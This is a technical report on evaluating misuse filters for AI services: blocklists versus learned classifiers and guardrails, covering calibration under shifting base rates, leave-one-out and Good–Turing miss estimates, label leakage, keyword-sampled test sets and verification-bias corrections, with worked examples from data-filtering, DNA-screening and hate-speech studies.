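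Balanced benchmarks can also contain unusually difficult benign items. XSTest, one of the seven benchmarks in Safety-Flag, includes harmless prompts written to look dangerous. Llama Guard 3's error rates in Hu's test imply a precision of 93% when half the items are harmful, but only 12% when 1% are. The 12% figure may be too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, where fewer innocent requests look suspicious. Still, measured precision has also been low at a realistic rate of harm. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested existing classifiers on a set in which 3.6% of the items were harmful. Their precision ranged from 5% to 50%, partly because their developers had trained them on other definitions of harm.

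### Correcting both filters or neither

Suppose the base rate in the shared example falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the correction's assumption holds. Of 100,000 requests, 100 are now misuse, and both filters keep the same hit and false-alarm rates. The old probabilities are the learned filter's original scores and the blocklist's precision and false omission rate at the 1% base rate. The table shows total penalties, with a constant forecast of the base rate for reference.

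| | Brier, old probabilities | Brier, corrected | Logarithmic, old probabilities | Logarithmic, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 94.1 | 75.1 | 893.7 | 499.6 |
| Learned filter | 210.5 | 92.0 | 944.3 | 461.1 |
| Constant forecast | 108.0 | 99.9 | 1,464.5 | 790.7 |

With both filters corrected, the blocklist has the better Brier score and the learned filter the better logarithmic score, as they did at 1%. Correcting only one filter can reverse either result. Correcting only the learned filter gives it the better Brier score, 92.0 against 94.1, and correcting only the blocklist gives it the better logarithmic score, 499.6 against 944.3.

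Raw scores are right for testing a product as shipped, when the customer will act on the number that the filter displays. At a threshold of 0.50, the uncorrected learned filter would still block its top group, which now holds 60 misuse requests and about 404 benign ones. The resulting loss is 222 points, compared with 50 for blocking nothing, and a test of the product should count this defect. The equivalent for the blocklist is the loss from its unadjusted decisions at the same threshold, which is also about 50.

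Scoring the filters on probabilities corrected for the new base rate tests how much each filter's output reveals about a request. This test is more useful to a developer who can make the correction before deployment. Both filters must use the same estimate of the new base rate, taken from earlier traffic. If the test set has the wrong base rate, the analyst must also weight its items to match real traffic. For a balanced set and a 1% target, each misuse item gets a weight of 0.02 and each benign item 1.98. Without these weights, the test would penalize a filter whose corrected probabilities are accurate for live traffic.

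### Guardrails that return only a verdict

Some language-model filters return no usable score. Hu could not calculate a token-based ECE for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini because its interface hides the token probabilities, and had to rely on the confidence given in the model's answer. Many commercial guardrails return only a decision, so an analyst can compare them in the same ways as a blocklist.

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tried to get a separate probability of misuse for each request. They had a second model read the request and the guardrail's verdict and estimate the chance that the verdict was right. If the guardrail blocked the request, that chance is the probability of misuse. If it passed the request, the probability of misuse is the remainder, so an 80% chance that the pass is right means a 20% probability of misuse. They tested the method on three guardrails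 and 13 datasets, holding out each dataset in turn and using the others as labelled examples.

The estimates of whether a guardrail's verdict was right were useful for ranking verdicts but poor as probabilities. When a fine-tuned Phi-4 model judged the verdicts of GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the fifth it rated most likely to be right were right about 37 percentage points more often than the fifth it rated least likely. The lowest expected calibration error in any combination was 0.206. Coding the same guardrail's verdicts as 0 or 1, which assumes they are always right, gave an error of 0.307. Faulkner and colleagues warn against reading the values as estimates of accuracy in production.

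Using a second model to judge only the blocklist's verdicts would also make a comparison with a learned filter unfair. Unlike a table of past results, the second model reads the request. With only two possible labels, judging a verdict wrong is the same as giving the opposite verdict, so the second model is itself a filter. In one test, GPT-5.4 judged the verdicts of a guardrail that was right 58% of the time, and its judgments were right about 84% of the time. A blocklist with probabilities from such a model might well beat a learned filter, but much of its advantage would come from the second model. A fair comparison would enter the blocklist and second model as a combined system and give the learned filter the same help.

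## How the choice of rules and test documents changes a blocklist's hit rate

This report has so far assumed that the blocklist catches 50% of misuse requests. In practice, the measured hit rate depends on where the rules came from and which documents the tester chose. If the rule writers had read the misuse requests used in the test, the measured rate would be too high. In the shared example, a small error of this kind would change which system scores better. With 5 false alarms, the 0/1-coded blocklist has a better Brier score than the learned filter only if it catches at least 44 of the 100 misuse requests. If seven of its 50 hits came from rules that someone wrote for those requests, it would catch only about 43 on similar new traffic, and its total squared error would be about 62, against the learned filter's 61.8.

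### A list built from past incidents

Suppose a company has a record of 200 misuse incidents, each containing one telltale pattern, such as a phrase, and puts every pattern on a blocklist. The blocklist's hit rate on those 200 incidents will be 100%, no matter how poorly it does on new ones.

Leave-one-out testing gives a more useful figure. The developer removes one incident, builds the list from the other 199, checks whether the list catches the removed one, and repeats this for all 200. The list catches a removed incident only if some other incident has the same pattern. If 60 incidents have patterns that no other incident shares, the test records 60 misses and 140 catches, a hit rate of 70%.

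The developer can calculate the miss rate without building 200 lists, by dividing the number of patterns seen exactly once by the number of incidents, which gives 60/200 = 30%. Statisticians call this the *Good–Turing estimate* of the missing mass, the total probability of everything not yet seen. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to work by Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

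To see why it works, let p_j be the share of all incidents that have pattern j. The chance that n independent incidents all lack the pattern is (1 − p_j)^n. A list built from n incidents will therefore miss, on average, this share of new ones:

expected miss rate = Σ p_j(1 − p_j)^n.

The chance that pattern j occurs exactly once among n incidents is n·p_j(1 − p_j)^(n−1). Adding this up over all patterns and dividing by n gives the average value of the estimate:

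expected Good–Turing estimate = Σ p_j(1 − p_j)^(n−1).

The two formulas differ only in the exponent. On average, the estimate equals the miss rate of a list built from n − 1 incidents, so it slightly overstates the miss rate of the full list. *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) notes that this bias shrinks as the sample grows. Here the bias can't exceed 1/200, or half a percentage point.

Luck matters more, because one list of 200 incidents may happen to include more of the common patterns than another. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound that implies a chance of at most e^(−2), or 13.5%, that a list's true miss rate is at least 10 points above average. This is a worst case, and the real chance is probably much smaller.

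The calculation makes no assumption about how common each pattern is, but it assumes that incidents are independent and that future ones come from the same distribution. It is also less reliable in relative than in absolute terms. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that no estimator of the missing mass is consistent in relative terms without some restriction on the distribution. For a very good list, an estimated miss rate of 0.5% could be off by less than a percentage point but still wrong by a large factor.

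The assumption that misuse requests are independent is doubtful. If every attacker in the record had tried twice with the same pattern, every pattern would occur at least twice, and leave-one-out testing would give a hit rate of 100%. In that case, the developer should leave out all of an attacker's requests together. The assumption that the distribution is stable is also doubtful, because people who misuse a system change their methods.

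### Rules that fit by chance

The list above includes every candidate pattern. Developers more often start with many candidate terms and keep the ones that do well on labelled examples. This selection can produce a high hit rate on those examples even when none of the terms has any real predictive value.

Suppose a developer has a test set of 10,000 requests, 100 of them misuse, and considers 10,000 terms unrelated to misuse, each appearing on average once in 10,000 requests. The developer keeps any term that appears in at least one misuse request and in no benign ones. About 37 terms will pass by chance, and together they will catch about 31 of the 100 misuse requests with no false alarms. On the next 10,000 requests, the same terms will flag about 37, nearly all of them benign.

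Requiring each term to appear in two different misuse requests would cut the expected number of useless terms from 37 to about 0.2. It would also discard every pattern that appears only once in the record of 200 incidents, and many of those may be good rules. A person who understands why a phrase is suspicious has evidence for the rule beyond how often it has fired.

Some published hit rates are measured on the same documents that guided the blocklist's design. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies whether writing about AI in the training data affects how a model behaves. The researchers wrote a blocklist by hand to remove such writing. They labelled 529 documents, of which 230 depicted intelligent non-human entities in conflict with people, and aimed to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data.

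The researchers designed the list to catch all 230 documents, so its 100% hit rate on them puts no limit on its miss rate elsewhere. If the 230 had been a fresh random sample, catching all of them would have put the miss rate below 1.3% with 95% confidence. The list may still have served its purpose of removing most writing about AI, but *Alignment Pretraining* warns that the method is probably unsuitable for production training runs.

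### Drawing 6,178 terms from scientific papers

O'Brien and colleagues drew their terms from one set of documents and tested them on another. They started with two public collections of papers, one of 24,453 papers on topics that stand in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons and one of 66,360 papers on general biology. They split these into training, tuning and test sets.

The researchers used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract scientific terms that were unlikely to appear in ordinary text from each of the 15,231 target papers in the training set. They then used Llama to check whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. To remove terms that were common throughout biology, they tried several cut-offs on the tuning documents and chose 0.4, which kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in target papers. The final list had 6,178 terms and flagged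 only documents that contained at least two of them.

The second stage, which reviewed flagged documents, was a learned filter fine-tuned from the small language model ModernBERT-Large. It scored long documents in chunks, and O'Brien and colleagues discarded a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105. They chose that threshold because it removed about 5% of the documents in the last stage of training, so it doesn't imply that they considered one miss as bad as 94 false alarms. That interpretation would also require the score to be a calibrated probability for the whole document, and the highest of several chunk scores isn't.

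They tested the blocklist on two sets of documents. The first contains target and benign papers from the test part, and versions of them that a language model rewrote as articles, lectures or exams. The second adds web pages that Llama labelled. The numbers of flagged documents below are approximate because they are calculated from the published hit rates and precision.

| | Papers only | Papers and web pages |
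|---|---|---|
| Target documents | 9,782 | 10,809 |
| Target documents flagged | 9,588 | 10,616 |
| Benign documents | 12,884 | 19,521 |
| Benign documents flagged | 6,864 | 13,500 |
| Hit rate | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| False-alarm rate | 53% | 69% |
| Precision | 58% | 44% |

The 98% hit rate was measured on papers that had not supplied any terms. The researchers also kept all versions of a paper in the same part of the data, so the list was never tested on a rewrite of a paper that had supplied its terms. Still, the test was fairly easy, because the papers belong to the same collection as the ones that supplied the terms, and three quarters of the target documents are rewrites. For the lectures, the model was also instructed to keep all technical terminology, which is what a blocklist matches. A discussion of the same subject in everyday language would be harder to catch.

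### Test documents that the list had already flagged

O'Brien and colleagues had Llama label only web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so every benign page they added to the test was bound to be a false alarm, and all 1,027 added target pages were bound to be hits. They added 6,637 benign pages, and false alarms rose by about 6,636, which accounts for the whole increase in the false-alarm rate from 53% to 69%. The drop in precision from 58% to 44% therefore doesn't show that the blocklist does worse on web pages than on papers.

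This choice of documents has a large effect on the scores, even with the same rules. With 0/1 coding, the blocklist's Brier score is about 0.31 on the first set and 0.45 on the second, both worse than the constant forecast's scores of 0.25 and 0.23. Recalibration makes the blocklist better than the constant forecast, but its skill score still falls from 0.25 on the first set to 0.12 on the second.

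The second set would also be unfair to the blocklist in a comparison with an independent learned filter. It contains thousands of web pages that the blocklist got wrong, but none that the blocklist correctly passed and the learned filter would have wrongly flagged. The pages were included to make the training and test data more like the varied text that the second-stage filter would review, and they were useful for that.

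The false-alarm rate must be far lower on ordinary web text. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main training set, so even if every flag had been a false alarm, the rate couldn't have been much above 8.4%. The rate is much higher on the test sets because most of their benign papers are about biology and use its vocabulary.

Llama labeled 11% of about 75,000 flagged web pages as on target. If those pages are typical and the labels use the right definition of the target, the blocklist's precision on web text is roughly 11% and its false-alarm rate about 7.5%. Precision is lower than in the test on papers because target documents are so rare on the web.

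Nobody knows the hit rate on web text, because measuring it would require labels for pages that the blocklist passed. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' accuracy on the real training data, since labelling enough of it was too difficult. They inferred from how little the resulting models knew about the target subjects that the filters had caught enough.

### Models trained after one or two stages of filtering

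To find out, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, filtered with the blocklist alone or with both stages. The filtering could differ between the main part of training and a shorter final part with more scientific text. The target score below averages two kinds of multiple-choice test, on which guessing gives 25%. The general score averages four benchmarks.

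| Main training | Final training | Target knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 31.0% | 56.2% |

Every filter removed most of the knowledge that raised scores above guessing, and the four combinations scored within about a point of each other. The blocklist alone discarded 9.36% of the documents in the final part of training, and the two stages together discarded 4.96%. The second stage may have preserved a little general knowledge, but with only one model for each combination, differences of a point or two could be chance.

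False alarms do little harm here because the researchers can replace a discarded document. In a blog post about the work, O'Brien and colleagues write that the results made them think filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much. The same blocklist would be a poor choice for live requests, because a false-alarm rate of 7.5% would block about 740 innocent requests in the shared example, where the example's own blocklist blocks 5.

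Learned filters can have low precision too. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to keep medical knowledge out of a model, used a learned filter with a threshold set to miss very little. The filter removed 99% of the medical documents in a test set, at a precision of 45%. At the threshold with the best F1 score, 15% of the medical documents would have remained. A learned filter that weights misses heavily enough can therefore look much like O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist.

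Both stages of O'Brien and colleagues' filter mistakenly flagged some of the same documents, including a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short and a programmer's question about how to protect software from reverse engineering.

### Holding out whole sources and families

Learned filters also do better on familiar material. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes to detect malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets with a total of about 105,000 prompts. In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an area under the ROC curve of 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, the area fell to 0.912. Probes on three other models lost between 8 and 16.5 points.

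One likely reason is that 11 of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts. A probe can then do well by recognizing the dataset, for instance by learning that anything formatted like a company email is benign. The loss is hard to predict. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% for one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% for another. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

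A probe and a blocklist must be tested on the same kind of unfamiliar material. Comparing the probe's 0.996 with a blocklist's leave-one-out result would favour the probe, while comparing the probe's held-out result with a blocklist's 100% on its own incidents would favour the blocklist.

The held-out group can also be a biological family. In *CRC-Screen*, Hasan (2026) studied the screening of custom DNA orders, which usually compares each order with a list of known hazards, much as a blocklist does. Hasan drew 200 hazardous and 400 harmless entries from a public protein database and ran ten tests, each leaving out one family of hazards. The system combined a similarity search, a panel of five language models that read each entry's description, and a measure of how close that description was to those of known hazards.

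The similarity search and the description measure both depend on a reference set of known hazards. Hasan rebuilt this set for every test, using only hazards from the training data. With a single reference set for all ten tests, members of the held-out family would have helped identify one another.

Hasan also chose the threshold on separate data, to keep the expected share of missed hazards to 5% before allowing for the change of family. The similarity search alone then flagged every harmless entry in all ten tests, because it couldn't distinguish a new family of hazards from harmless proteins. The combined system missed none of the 138 held-out hazards and flagged one harmless entry.

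There are several reasons to doubt that the combined system would do as well on a really new hazard. The instructions to the language models include examples of hazards, and Hasan acknowledges that some may belong to the held-out family. The labels come from a keyword in the database, and the models also receive the keyword field. The paper doesn't say whether Hasan removed the label from it. The models may also have been trained on text about every family, and a developer can't remove a family from a language model as easily as from a reference list.

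The tests are also small, with 5 to 29 hazards each. Catching 5 out of 5 is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 45%. The similarity search was deliberately simple, and Hasan couldn't compare it with the systems that DNA companies use.

Testing on a held-out family measures performance on new kinds of misuse, but most misuse may be familiar. If a blocklist catches 80% of familiar misuse and 10% of new kinds, and a fifth of next month's misuse is new, its overall hit rate will be 66%. To predict the overall rate, a developer needs to estimate the share of misuse that will be new, as well as the two hit rates.

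### Setting up the test

The simplest safeguard is to freeze the rules before anyone who can change them sees the test documents. If the rule writers look at the misses and add terms for them, that test becomes development data and they need a new test. The same applies to a learned filter's weights, threshold and instructions. Fomin tested four ways of asking a language model to judge prompts. Depending on the wording, the model caught between 11% and 93% of one type of attack, with false-alarm rates from 1.4% to 18.9%. Choosing the best wording after seeing these results would be as unfair as adding terms to a blocklist after seeing its misses.

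Splitting the data by time often matches real use most closely. Suppose the company with 200 incidents builds its list from the first 160, and the list catches 22 of the last 40, or 55%. Some of the drop from 70% could be luck, and a list based on fewer incidents should do slightly worse, but a drop this large would still suggest that methods of misuse are changing. A split by family is better when the main worry is a kind of attack nobody has seen before. A developer with enough data can do both.

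For a fair comparison, both filters should have the same development data. In O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline, the learned filter trained on more than 53,000 benign web pages that the blocklist had flagged, while the blocklist's terms came from scientific papers. This made sense because the two filters worked together, but in a comparison it would give the learned filter an advantage. A rule writer with the same pages could have dropped terms that repeatedly flagged pandemic news.

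Tuning effort is harder to equalize. A team might spend months training a learned filter and compare it with a list written in an afternoon. Evaluators can at least set the same limits on working hours and on the number of versions each side may try, and report both. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes one difference by setting every classifier's threshold to flag exactly 20% of the tokens in the training data. The comparison then depends on how well each classifier ranks the text rather than how strict its designers made it.

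A developer could similarly make O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist stricter by requiring only one matching term, or more lenient by requiring three. The number of matching terms is a crude score, which the developer could recalibrate like any other.

Results for each rule show how much of the blocklist's hit total comes from a few rules. In the shared example, rule A made 30 of the blocklist's 50 hits. If all 30 requests came from one group of attackers, the blocklist caught only 20 of the other 70 misuse requests, or 29%. For each rule, it helps to report the number of blocks, the number of hits that no other rule made, and the number of separate incidents that led someone to write it. A rule that was written because of one incident and has never fired since could be valuable or useless, and readers can't tell which from the total hit rate.

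### One list or a way of making lists

A developer choosing a filter for next month needs to know how good one particular blocklist is, and can find out by freezing the list and scoring it on a fresh test set. Testing one list can't show whether blocklists are worse than learned filters in general, because another writer might have produced a much better or worse list.

King, Lam and Roberts, in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, found that people are very bad at choosing keywords for finding documents on a subject, although most think it is easy. They also found that two people's lists for the same subject are likely to overlap very little, a finding Wankmüller (2022) cites in *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems*.

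Wankmüller compared keyword lists with learned classifiers on three tasks: finding German tweets about refugees, posts that insult disabled people, and news articles about crude oil. With 1,000 labelled training documents, the classifiers' average F1 scores were 0.19 to 0.48 higher than the keyword lists'. The classifiers used active learning, in which the program picks the documents that people label next. Wankmüller expects keyword lists to do about as well as classifiers on subjects with only a few common names, such as a person or an organization. By the same reasoning, a blocklist should work better against misuse involving a few specific products than against something as varied as fraud.

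Evaluators could judge a method of writing blocklists by giving several teams the same development data. Suppose five teams write blocklists for the shared example, and their 0/1-coded Brier totals are 48, 55, 61, 66 and 75. The average is 61, almost the same as the learned filter's 61.8. Reporting only the best list would make blocklists look much better than the learned filter, and reporting only the worst would make them look much worse. A developer may deploy the best of the five, but should choose it on development data and then test it on new requests. Learned filters also vary from one training run to the next, so evaluators should score several runs of those too.

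Leave-one-out testing evaluates the procedure for making the list too, because each of the 200 tests uses a slightly different list. It works well when a program makes the list, since the program can be rerun without some of its source material. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' method of extracting terms with a language model could be rerun with some of the papers left out. A person who has read all 200 incidents can't forget one and rewrite the list, so a test of handwritten rules needs either later incidents or writers who haven't seen the test incidents.

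## Which labels and which traffic the comparison uses

Every score in the shared example depends on which 100 of the 10,000 requests someone labelled as misuse. Those labels can favour one filter, and so can the way a developer gathers the requests. A table of where the two filters agree makes these effects easier to follow. For each of the learned filter's four scores, it shows how many requests the blocklist blocks and how many it lets through.

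| Learned filter's score | Misuse, blocked | Misuse, passed | Benign, blocked | Benign, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 35 | 25 | 2 | 38 |
| 0.10 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 179 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1,484 |
| 0.0006 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8,194 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 5 | 9,895 |

### Labels that copy one of the filters

If the labels come from a rule or model much like one of the filters, the scores don't measure how well either filter detects harm. Suppose the company's policy defines misuse as any request that contains a forbidden term. The misuse is then exactly the 55 requests the blocklist blocks, so the blocklist's 0/1-coded Brier total is 0, while the learned filter's is 46.8. Suppose instead that a language model much like the learned filter labels the requests, and it marks as misuse exactly the 100 that the learned filter scores at 0.60. The learned filter's total is then 18.2 and the blocklist's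 is 81.

Real labels are rarely this one-sided, but the ranking can change even if the labelling model and the learned filter miss only a few of the same requests. Suppose the labelling model gets everything right except the 20 misuse requests that the learned filter scored at 0.01 or lower, which it marks as benign. The learned filter is no longer penalised for missing them, so its total falls from 61.8 to 42.2. The blocklist is no longer penalised for the 13 it missed, but the seven it caught now count as false alarms, so its total falls only from 55 to 49. The learned filter now has the lower total, although 99.8% of the labels are correct.

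This kind of overlap is common because language models are a cheap source of labels. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, used Llama both to choose blocklist terms and to label test pages. Human reviewers can also miss the same harms a filter misses. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that the people who audit content moderation at a large platform work from the same rulebook, training and tools as the system they check. If the rulebook is wrong, the audit won't reveal it. Labellers should at least work from a written definition of harm that refers to neither filter, and they should not see either filter's decisions.

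### Sequences of concern in DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order have struggled for years to define harm. They screen orders for "sequences of concern", which could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and check the customer when a screening tool flags one. Under US guidance from 2023, whether a sequence is of concern depends largely on whether it best matches something on official control lists. This definition suits tools that search for matches.

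The US standards agency NIST tested whether such tools agree. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 999 DNA fragments, half of concern and half benign. Four developers ran their tools on the fragments without knowing the labels, and NIST ran two more tools itself.

| Tool | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.8% | 0.4% | 99.7% |
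| B | 96.6% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
| C | 99.6% | 2.2% | 98.7% |
| D | 99.8% | 3.3% | 98.2% |
| E | 95.2% | 0.6% | 97.3% |
| F | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

All six tools agreed with NIST on 923 fragments, and a majority agreed with it on each of the rest. When a tool disagreed, it was usually the only one, and the disagreement was often over a definition. Developers differed, for example, on whether a gene that a bacterium needs for ordinary metabolism counts as harmful if it also helps the bacterium cause disease. In another case, a tool had searched a wider set of genomes than NIST had, so an answer counted as a mistake may have been correct under the official definition.

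An earlier version of one tool had a high hit rate but was less accurate than the others. After its developers took part in consensus-building exercises and harmonised its database, it scored above 95% on hit rate and 97% on accuracy, like the rest. Some of that gain came from moving the tool's definition closer to the test's. This is useful for setting a common standard, but it is weak evidence that the tool got better at recognising danger.

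The even split between harmful and benign fragments also makes the tools look better than they would in practice, since real order streams typically contain less than 5% flagged sequences. If 1% of orders were of concern and the error rates stayed the same, tool F's precision would be 83% and tool D's 23%, although their accuracies differ by less than two percentage points. Laird and colleagues propose pass marks of 95% for hit rate and 75% for accuracy. They set the accuracy mark low because they consider a missed sequence much worse than an unnecessary check. On an evenly split test, a tool that caught every harmful fragment could flag half of all benign fragments and still pass.

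A consortium of DNA companies, tool developers and scientists has since tried to settle the definition of a sequence of concern. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the consortium assembled about 1.1 million sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins, their uncontrolled relatives, common laboratory organisms and engineered DNA. The consortium took its initial labels from four screening systems. A sequence was labelled "Flag" if at least one system flagged it and none cleared it, and "No Flag" if at least two cleared it and none flagged it. These labels covered 80.5% of the sequences, but only 52.8% of those from controlled pathogens and toxins. The systems contradicted one another on 4.4%, and the rest were too uncertain to label.

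Under these rules, none of the four systems can have cleared a "Flag" sequence or flagged a "No Flag" one, so all four would make no definite errors on a test that used the initial labels. A fifth system could lose points wherever it was right and the four were wrong.

Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge "no inherent authority" in these tools' judgements. The consortium therefore wrote separate criteria, citing scientific literature for each risk assessment, and used them to correct the labels. In 11 months this reduced the number of disputed sequences by 44.3% for controlled viruses and 10.7% overall. The participating developers then updated their tools to match. A fair test of a new tool on the corrected labels would give its developers the same chance to adopt the criteria.

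### Test sets gathered with keywords

A random sample of traffic contains little misuse, so researchers often search for it with keywords. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) explains that this leaves out all the hate speech that doesn't match the keywords. Random sampling covers every kind, but it is inefficient because fewer than 3% of Twitter posts are hateful.

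The effect is large if the search terms are also on the blocklist. A developer who searched the shared example's traffic for the blocklist's own terms would collect 55 requests, all of them blocked. The hit rate would be 100%, because the test set would leave out the blocklist's 50 misses. On those 55 requests, the coded blocklist's Brier total is 5 and the learned filter's is 19.7. The false-alarm rate would also be 100%, but a reader might not notice with only five benign requests in the set.

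Learned filters can benefit from keyword sampling too, by learning the topics that the search brought in. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examined six datasets of abusive posts, none of them a pure random sample. The most widely used dataset came from a search with 17 query terms. Many of its sexist tweets were about women as football commentators, so "commentator" and "football" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse. A classifier trained on this dataset flagged 70% of 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport, although at most 5% of them were abusive.

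In ordinary cross-validation on that dataset, the classifier had an F1 score of 80.5%. Removing the 17 query terms lowered it to 76.3%, and removing 25 topic words instead lowered it to 74.7%. When Wiegand and colleagues trained the classifier on this dataset and tested it on the other five, its F1 score was between 53% and 62%.

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random, without using keywords, from a single day in September 2022. The tweets covered eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three people labelled each one. About 0.7% were hateful, so finding each hateful tweet took more than 400 judgements. They tested publicly available detection models using *average precision*, the area under a curve of precision against hit rate. Average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on purpose-written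 test sentences.

Some of this gap comes from how average precision is calculated. A random filter's average precision equals the base rate, so the measure falls when hate is rarer, even if the model separates the two classes equally well. But the models also confused hateful tweets with tweets that were offensive but not hateful, which were 2.5 to 19 times as common, depending on the language or country. These offensive tweets made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best model for each language or country scored highest.

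### Misses that nobody reviews

On live traffic, staff usually review only the requests a filter blocks, so the filter in use determines which requests get labels. If that filter is the blocklist, staff will know of only the 50 misuse requests it caught. The learned filter's top group contains 35 of those 50. The measured hit rates are therefore 100% for the blocklist and 70% for the learned filter, while the true rates are 50% and 60%.

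Checking only flagged items can also make a poor filter look excellent. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives the example of a language model that marks job adverts as offering remote work. A researcher who checked only a sample of the marked adverts would have found almost all of them correctly labelled, but would not have learned how many remote jobs the model had missed.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that reviewing flagged items, however many, can't reveal how much misuse a filter passed. Suppose two worlds have identical blocked requests, but every passed request is innocent in one and misuse in the other. The labels on the blocked requests are the same in both, so a reviewer who has only those labels can't tell which world is real.

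Reviewing a random sample of passes does provide the missing information, as long as the developer accounts for the small share reviewed. Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, work through an imaginary cancer scan given to 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But each biopsy after a normal scan represents ten patients, so those 5 cancers represent 50. After a similar adjustment for the abnormal scans, the scan caught an estimated 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

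The general method is *inverse-probability weighting*. If the developer reviews a passed request with probability q and finds misuse, that request counts as 1/q misses. Each passed misuse request then adds 1/q with probability q and nothing otherwise, so it adds one miss on average. The probabilities can differ between requests, so the developer can more often review requests that are more likely to be misses. The next table shows a possible result in the shared example if the developer sets the probabilities by the learned filter's score.

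| Learned filter's score | Passed by blocklist | Chance of review | Misuse found | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 63 | 1 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.10 | 191 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 1,494 | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.0006 | 8,197 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| All | 9,945 | | 33 | | 47 |

The true number of misses is 50. The estimate of 47 gives the blocklist a hit rate of 50/97, or 52%, while the raw count of 33 would give 60%. This audit takes about 1,280 labels, and its estimate has a standard error of about 9 misses. Spreading the same number of labels evenly over all passes would roughly double the standard error, to 18. The same weights can also multiply each request's Brier or logarithmic penalty, so one audit can serve both filters.

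*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a Pinterest model that decides which posts need human review for quality. Reviewers see every post the model escalates but audit only a sample of those it passes, so the system records whether each label came from a review or an audit, and how likely the audit was. It also caps extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but tends to understate misses where audits are rarest. In the table above, a cap of 5 would halve the weight of any misuse found in the lowest group.

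When two tests are involved, the chance of verification may depend on both results. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* therefore calculates a separate weight for each combination of results. Arifin and Yusof (2025) note in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* that such corrections usually assume verification is "missing at random". This means that only the recorded information affected which cases were checked. A random audit satisfies this assumption by design, but an audit in which reviewers pick out passes that look suspicious to them does not.

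Weighting doesn't make an estimate reliable when very few misses were found. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding two cancers after normal scans instead of five would raise the corrected hit rate from 57% to 77%, and finding one would raise it to 87%. In the audit above, finding one misuse request in the lowest group would likewise have raised the estimate from 47 misses to 57. Wrong labels can also distort the estimate. If reviewers mistakenly marked one in 1,000 benign requests as misuse, the roughly 820 audited requests in the lowest group would add about eight nonexistent misses to the estimate on average.

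Showing that misses are rare takes a lot of labels. To be 95% confident that a filter missed fewer than ten misuse requests among the 9,945 it passed, a developer would have to review about 2,600 of those requests at random and find no misuse. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that no other valid method can do much better, even if it adapts as it goes and has labels for everything the filter flagged.

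Showing that a filter has missed a lot can take much less work. Agarwal and colleagues point out that confirmed user reports put a lower limit on the number of misses, even if few people report them. A lack of reports, however, doesn't show that misses are rare. Suppose staff confirm reports of 12 misuse requests that the blocklist passed, and at most 10% of those confirmations are mistaken. The blocklist then missed at least 11 requests, so if it had 50 hits, its hit rate is at most 82%.

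A developer who only wants to know which filter makes better decisions can skip most of the labelling. At a threshold of 0.50, the learned filter blocks its top group of 100 and disagrees with the blocklist on 81 requests. The two filters are right or wrong together on all the others, so labelling those 81 is enough to determine which did better on this traffic. This holds for any relative weighting of missed misuse and wrongful blocks under which the learned filter should still block the same requests. Labelling only those 81 won't find the 25 misuse requests that both filters missed.

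### Whether the difference could be luck

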